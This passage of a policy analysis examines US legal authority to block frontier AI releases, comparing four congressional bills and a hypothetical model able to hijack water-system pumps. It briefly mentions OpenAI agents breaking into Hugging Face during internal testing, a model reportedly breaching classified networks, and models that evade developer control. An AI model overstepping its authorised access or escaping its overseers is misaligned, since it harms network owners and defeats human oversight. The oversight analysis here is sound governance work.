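The leading precedent is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman feared that a strike would halt steel production, so he ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. No statute authorized the seizure. Truman reported it to Congress the next morning and again 12 days later, and Congress did nothing. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that he lacked the power to seize the mills, even though he had informed Congress.

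Later courts have relied most on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. Jackson wrote that the President's power is strongest when Congress has authorized an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the President acts against Congress's wishes. He put the steel seizure in the weakest category because Congress had provided other ways to handle such disputes.

The President can order the NSA to test a model it already has or tell agencies to repair their networks, but the authority to give orders to private companies is less clear. For example, no statute would clearly support an order forbidding an American developer to release a model to Americans. Congress has not rejected such a power, but several of its members have proposed creating it, and a judge might infer from their proposals that they did not think it already existed.

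An administration would probably claim that an older statute already gives it the authority it needs. Courts then apply the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear authorization from Congress before it uses a power of vast economic or political significance. In 2021 the Supreme Court effectively ended a pandemic ban on evictions because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention lacked that authorization. The agency had relied on a 1944 law that mentions measures such as fumigation and pest extermination. The Court named the doctrine the following year in *West Virginia v. EPA*.

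The June export order on Anthropic's models affected far fewer people than the eviction ban did. But if using a model over the internet counts as an export, Commerce could control foreign access to a lot of ordinary software, and a court would probably want clearer words from Congress before accepting that. The government could reply that courts should be more lenient in national security cases, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh has argued for something close to this. However, in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Court held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorize tariffs, despite the President's claim of a foreign emergency. Three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, while the other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough.

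### Five things to do with a secret finding

Officials who learn something alarming about a model may want to warn people, get access to the model, make its developer disclose more, stop or delay its release, or protect the information that agencies and companies share. They need Congress for some of these steps much more than for others.

Warnings rarely require a new statute. The NSA can tell a software vendor about a flaw, and CISA can publish an advisory or order civilian agencies to fix their systems. Congress has also let CISA subpoena internet providers to identify the owner of a vulnerable system, so that CISA can contact the owner, who can ignore the warning. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency tried to go further by announcing that existing inspections of water systems had to cover cybersecurity. Three states sued, a federal appeals court put the policy on hold, and the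 agency withdrew it.

The government can get access to a model by agreement if the developer is willing. The Congressional Research Service noted that earlier agreements gave the Commerce Department's standards institute access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, before and after release, but did not include every frontier developer. The government can also make access a condition of a federal contract, or test a released model as a customer. If a developer refuses to hand over an unreleased model, officials might turn to the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President make companies put defense orders first. They would have to argue that a demand to inspect a product is an order for it, which seems hard to defend.

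In a 2023 executive order, President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers report large training runs and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order before any court decided whether the Act allowed this. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state, but a dangerous ability found in testing would not usually count as an incident if it has harmed nobody. Congress can subpoena a company about a particular model, but a standing federal duty to report such findings needs a statute.

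The government most clearly needs Congress to act when it wants to stop a release. A developer may agree to wait, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. If a developer refuses, export law could at most block access by foreign users, and its use for AI services is legally doubtful. Even under a clear statute, a developer could argue that publishing a model is speech protected by the First Amendment, or that the government had denied it a fair hearing.

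Existing secrecy laws mostly allow information to be shielded, but only Congress can override state public-records laws or remove the risk of an antitrust suit when rival developers cooperate. In July, a Democrat and a Republican from each chamber proposed a bill that would let developers share information about AI security threats and coordinate their responses (Office of Adam Schiff, 2026). The bill includes protections against anticompetitive behavior.

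### Four versions of a federal AI law

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June. The 269-page draft also covered matters such as workforce training. It would have required developers to publish a safety framework, report on their testing and notify regulators of serious incidents, but not to get approval before release, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. Licensed private auditors, called independent verification organizations in the draft, would have checked whether developers followed their own frameworks and whether their precautions were adequate.

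On July 23 Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the section on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from Trahan's office, defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, including any later substantial modification. The requirements varied with the developer's size and included audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, described a power to suspend development or deployment.

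Trahan released a revised version in November. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that the revision added a category of catastrophic risk for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking.

Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, introduced the MONITOR Act in a news release on December 3. In the House, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and then a discussion draft.

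| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act | Great American AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates models | Government staff inside AI companies | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Licensed independent verification organizations |
| Main requirement | Models must meet government safety standards | Developers need approval before release | Developers face evaluations but no binding federal safety standards | Developers must publish and follow their own frameworks |
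| Power to block | Commerce Secretary can block a release or issue emergency orders | Regulator can refuse approval | Government can block dangerous models | No approval needed before release |
| State AI laws | States may go further | States may go further | States may go further | Three-year ban on state rules for developing models |
| Status in early December | Discussion draft, with one Republican sponsor | Introduced in the Senate | Released by Trahan; the July version is H.R. 9925 | Discussion draft; its frontier section became the FRONTIER Act |

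The SAFE AI Act is the most demanding of the four. Its evaluators would test models both before a company used them internally and before release. That would cover cases like that of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during internal testing. The Commerce Department's testing center could also limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities and require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

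The bills' treatment of state laws changed most during the year. Bullock (*Congress Should Do Something*, 2026) called the Great American AI Act the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but thought its override of state laws would make it do more harm than good. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called such an override a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The July FRONTIER Act narrowed the override to new state laws on auditing, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. The later bills set a federal minimum instead.

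### Reports to Congress, company secrets and appeals

The sponsors have mostly emphasized what companies would have to tell the government, but Congress also needs to decide what the regulator must tell legislators. The existing duty to inform the intelligence committees might not cover findings by a regulator in the Commerce Department. A statute could therefore require the regulator to report every blocking order within a few days to those committees and to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles most AI bills. Any secret evidence would go in a classified annex.

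Company secrets would be at more risk under some bills than others. Evaluators who work inside a developer may see model weights and unpublished training methods, and could later work for a competitor. The Trade Secrets Act would bind the government evaluators under the SAFE AI Act, but not automatically the private auditors under the other bills. The statute or a contract would have to require those auditors to keep what they learn secret.

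*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Sara Jacobs's office, promises "strong government oversight and due process", along with civil penalties for violations. A new statute would be fairer to developers than an is-informed letter even if it only kept the usual right to challenge an agency's decision, here a blocking order, in court as unreasonable.

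If the government blocks a model because of a classified test, the developer's lawyers may still be unable to see the result they need to dispute. A statute could let cleared lawyers see it, or have a judge review it privately. The government could also give the developer an unclassified summary covering, for example, the type of system the model broke into and how often it succeeded. For a dangerous model, it seems reasonable to issue the order to block it first and hold the hearing soon afterward.

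### A dangerous finding a week before release

Suppose an American developer has given the NSA early access to a model. A week before the planned release, the NSA's testers find that the model can take control of the pumps at many American water systems with almost no human help. The model exploits a flaw in widely used control software, and the vendor needs a month to fix it.

Under current law, the NSA can alert the vendor and CISA the same day. It should also notify the intelligence committees, since this is probably significant enough to report. CISA can warn water companies, but a detailed public warning might help attackers before the fix is ready. The government can ask the developer to wait, and most large developers probably would.

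If the developer refuses, Commerce can send an is-informed letter barring foreign nationals from the model. A developer that can verify its users' nationality could still release the model on Monday to Americans, including any who want to attack a water system. The President could order the company to block the release entirely, but the company could sue and cite *Youngstown*. All this assumes that the NSA had the model. If the developer alone had found the problem, federal law would not generally have required it to tell anyone.

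The bills would lead to different outcomes:

- **SAFE AI Act.** Government evaluators might well have found the problem earlier, before the developer's own staff began using the model. The Commerce Secretary could block the release. But most of the act would take effect only after 18 months, while the emergency power would start almost immediately. During that period, the Secretary could stop a dangerous model but might still depend on the developer to learn about it.
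- **MONITOR Act.** The developer could not release the model on Monday without approval, so the regulator could simply withhold it. Officials would not have to win an argument within a week.
- **Revised FRONTIER Act.** The government could block the model if it judged the danger serious enough. Much would depend on whether an independent auditor had examined this model, or whether the NSA passed on its result in time.
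- **Great American AI Act.** The developer's published framework might commit it to delay, and an auditor could find that it had broken that commitment. The draft relied mainly on disclosure and audits, so it would have done more to expose a bad decision than to prevent one.

None of these powers would fix the flaw in the pumps, but a blocking order would give the vendor time to fix it. Another developer's model might find the same flaw within weeks, so the regulator would need to test competing models quickly and treat them alike, which Commerce did not do in June.

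### Voluntary cooperation or a public statute

The administration can argue that its voluntary approach is faster. Officials had a framework for testing models two months after the President signed Executive Order 14409, whereas most of the SAFE AI Act would not apply until 2028 even if Congress passed it immediately. Officials can also change a voluntary test as soon as models change, while a statute may become outdated. For example, a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations could miss a smaller model that gained dangerous skills through distillation. Companies may speak more freely to officials who are not preparing a case against them.

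In October the White House went further and set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). It has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. No federal statute requires them to comply, so the deadline is a good test of how much cooperation the administration can get. Schiff (2026) had already argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that a voluntary arrangement of this kind would not be enough and that Congress must require every company to accept independent monitors.

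In the August letter from Senator Mark Warner's office, five senators asked for a statute to make restrictions more predictable. They also argued that officials who use a power delegated by Congress must keep Congress "fully apprised". With a public law, companies would know what officials can demand, and the law would still apply if relations between a company and the White House broke down.

This argument is more persuasive than the administration's when a developer will not cooperate. The voluntary system has real advantages for developers that do cooperate, and a statute could preserve those advantages. Congress could let officials keep updating a classified test while setting in law who must take part, what the government may do with the result, and how a company can appeal.

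### How dangerous a model must be

Some companies accept a government power to block models but want to limit it. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model that evades its developer's control. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes these terms based on Politico's copy of the draft.

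With a numerical limit, officials would have to explain how a model could cause that much harm, and a judge could check their reasoning. That would make it harder to block a model just because its developer had annoyed the President, a protection developers have good reason to want after the June export order.

But this limit looks too strict. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably makes it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. If a model broke into classified networks, as Senator Warner said Mythos did, the stolen secrets might do enormous harm without killing anyone or causing damage that officials could measure in dollars. It is also hard to show that a danger is "imminent" before the public has the model.

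Warnings could also come too late, because independent evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department. In the water example, evaluators who finished on Monday could wait until Thursday, leaving officials four days to act. Requiring same-day notice for the worst findings would add little burden.

The opposite worry is that the government will be too slow. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticized a proposal under which CAISI would have to test each model before release but could not block it, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. An understaffed agency would stop very little under that proposal, but could hold up safe models for months under a licensing system such as the MONITOR Act's. Congress would have to fund enough testers under either approach. A short deadline with one extension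 for a specific, documented danger might be a fair compromise.

Long reviews and audit fees would hurt a start-up with one product more than they would hurt Google. The FRONTIER Act's size tiers address this, but a small developer can also build a dangerous model, so the emergency power should not depend on a company's revenue. A developer that pays a private auditor for its own evaluation has some influence over who gets the work. Anthropic's draft would allow such payments as long as they did not depend on the result. The institute thought that with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

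These bills would reduce secrecy less than its critics might expect. A public statute can still rely on a classified test, and a regulator could publish very little about the models it blocks. Without giving attackers much help, Congress could require a public notice of each order, with the developer's name and the general kind of danger, and an annual count of tests, approvals and refusals.

### The calendar in Congress

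Any of these bills that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse and have to be reintroduced. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pushed for a September committee vote on the FRONTIER Act, with new language on containing models during tests, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

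Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators also worked on a draft that would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would override state laws. Some Democrats feared that Republicans would try to pass their own preferred bill before the new Congress took over.

A power to stop models has some Republican support. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Energy and Commerce Committee, said in October that he favored a "kill switch" for models that "go rogue". From January, Democrats will decide which bills reach a vote, but a bill will need the President's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to become law.
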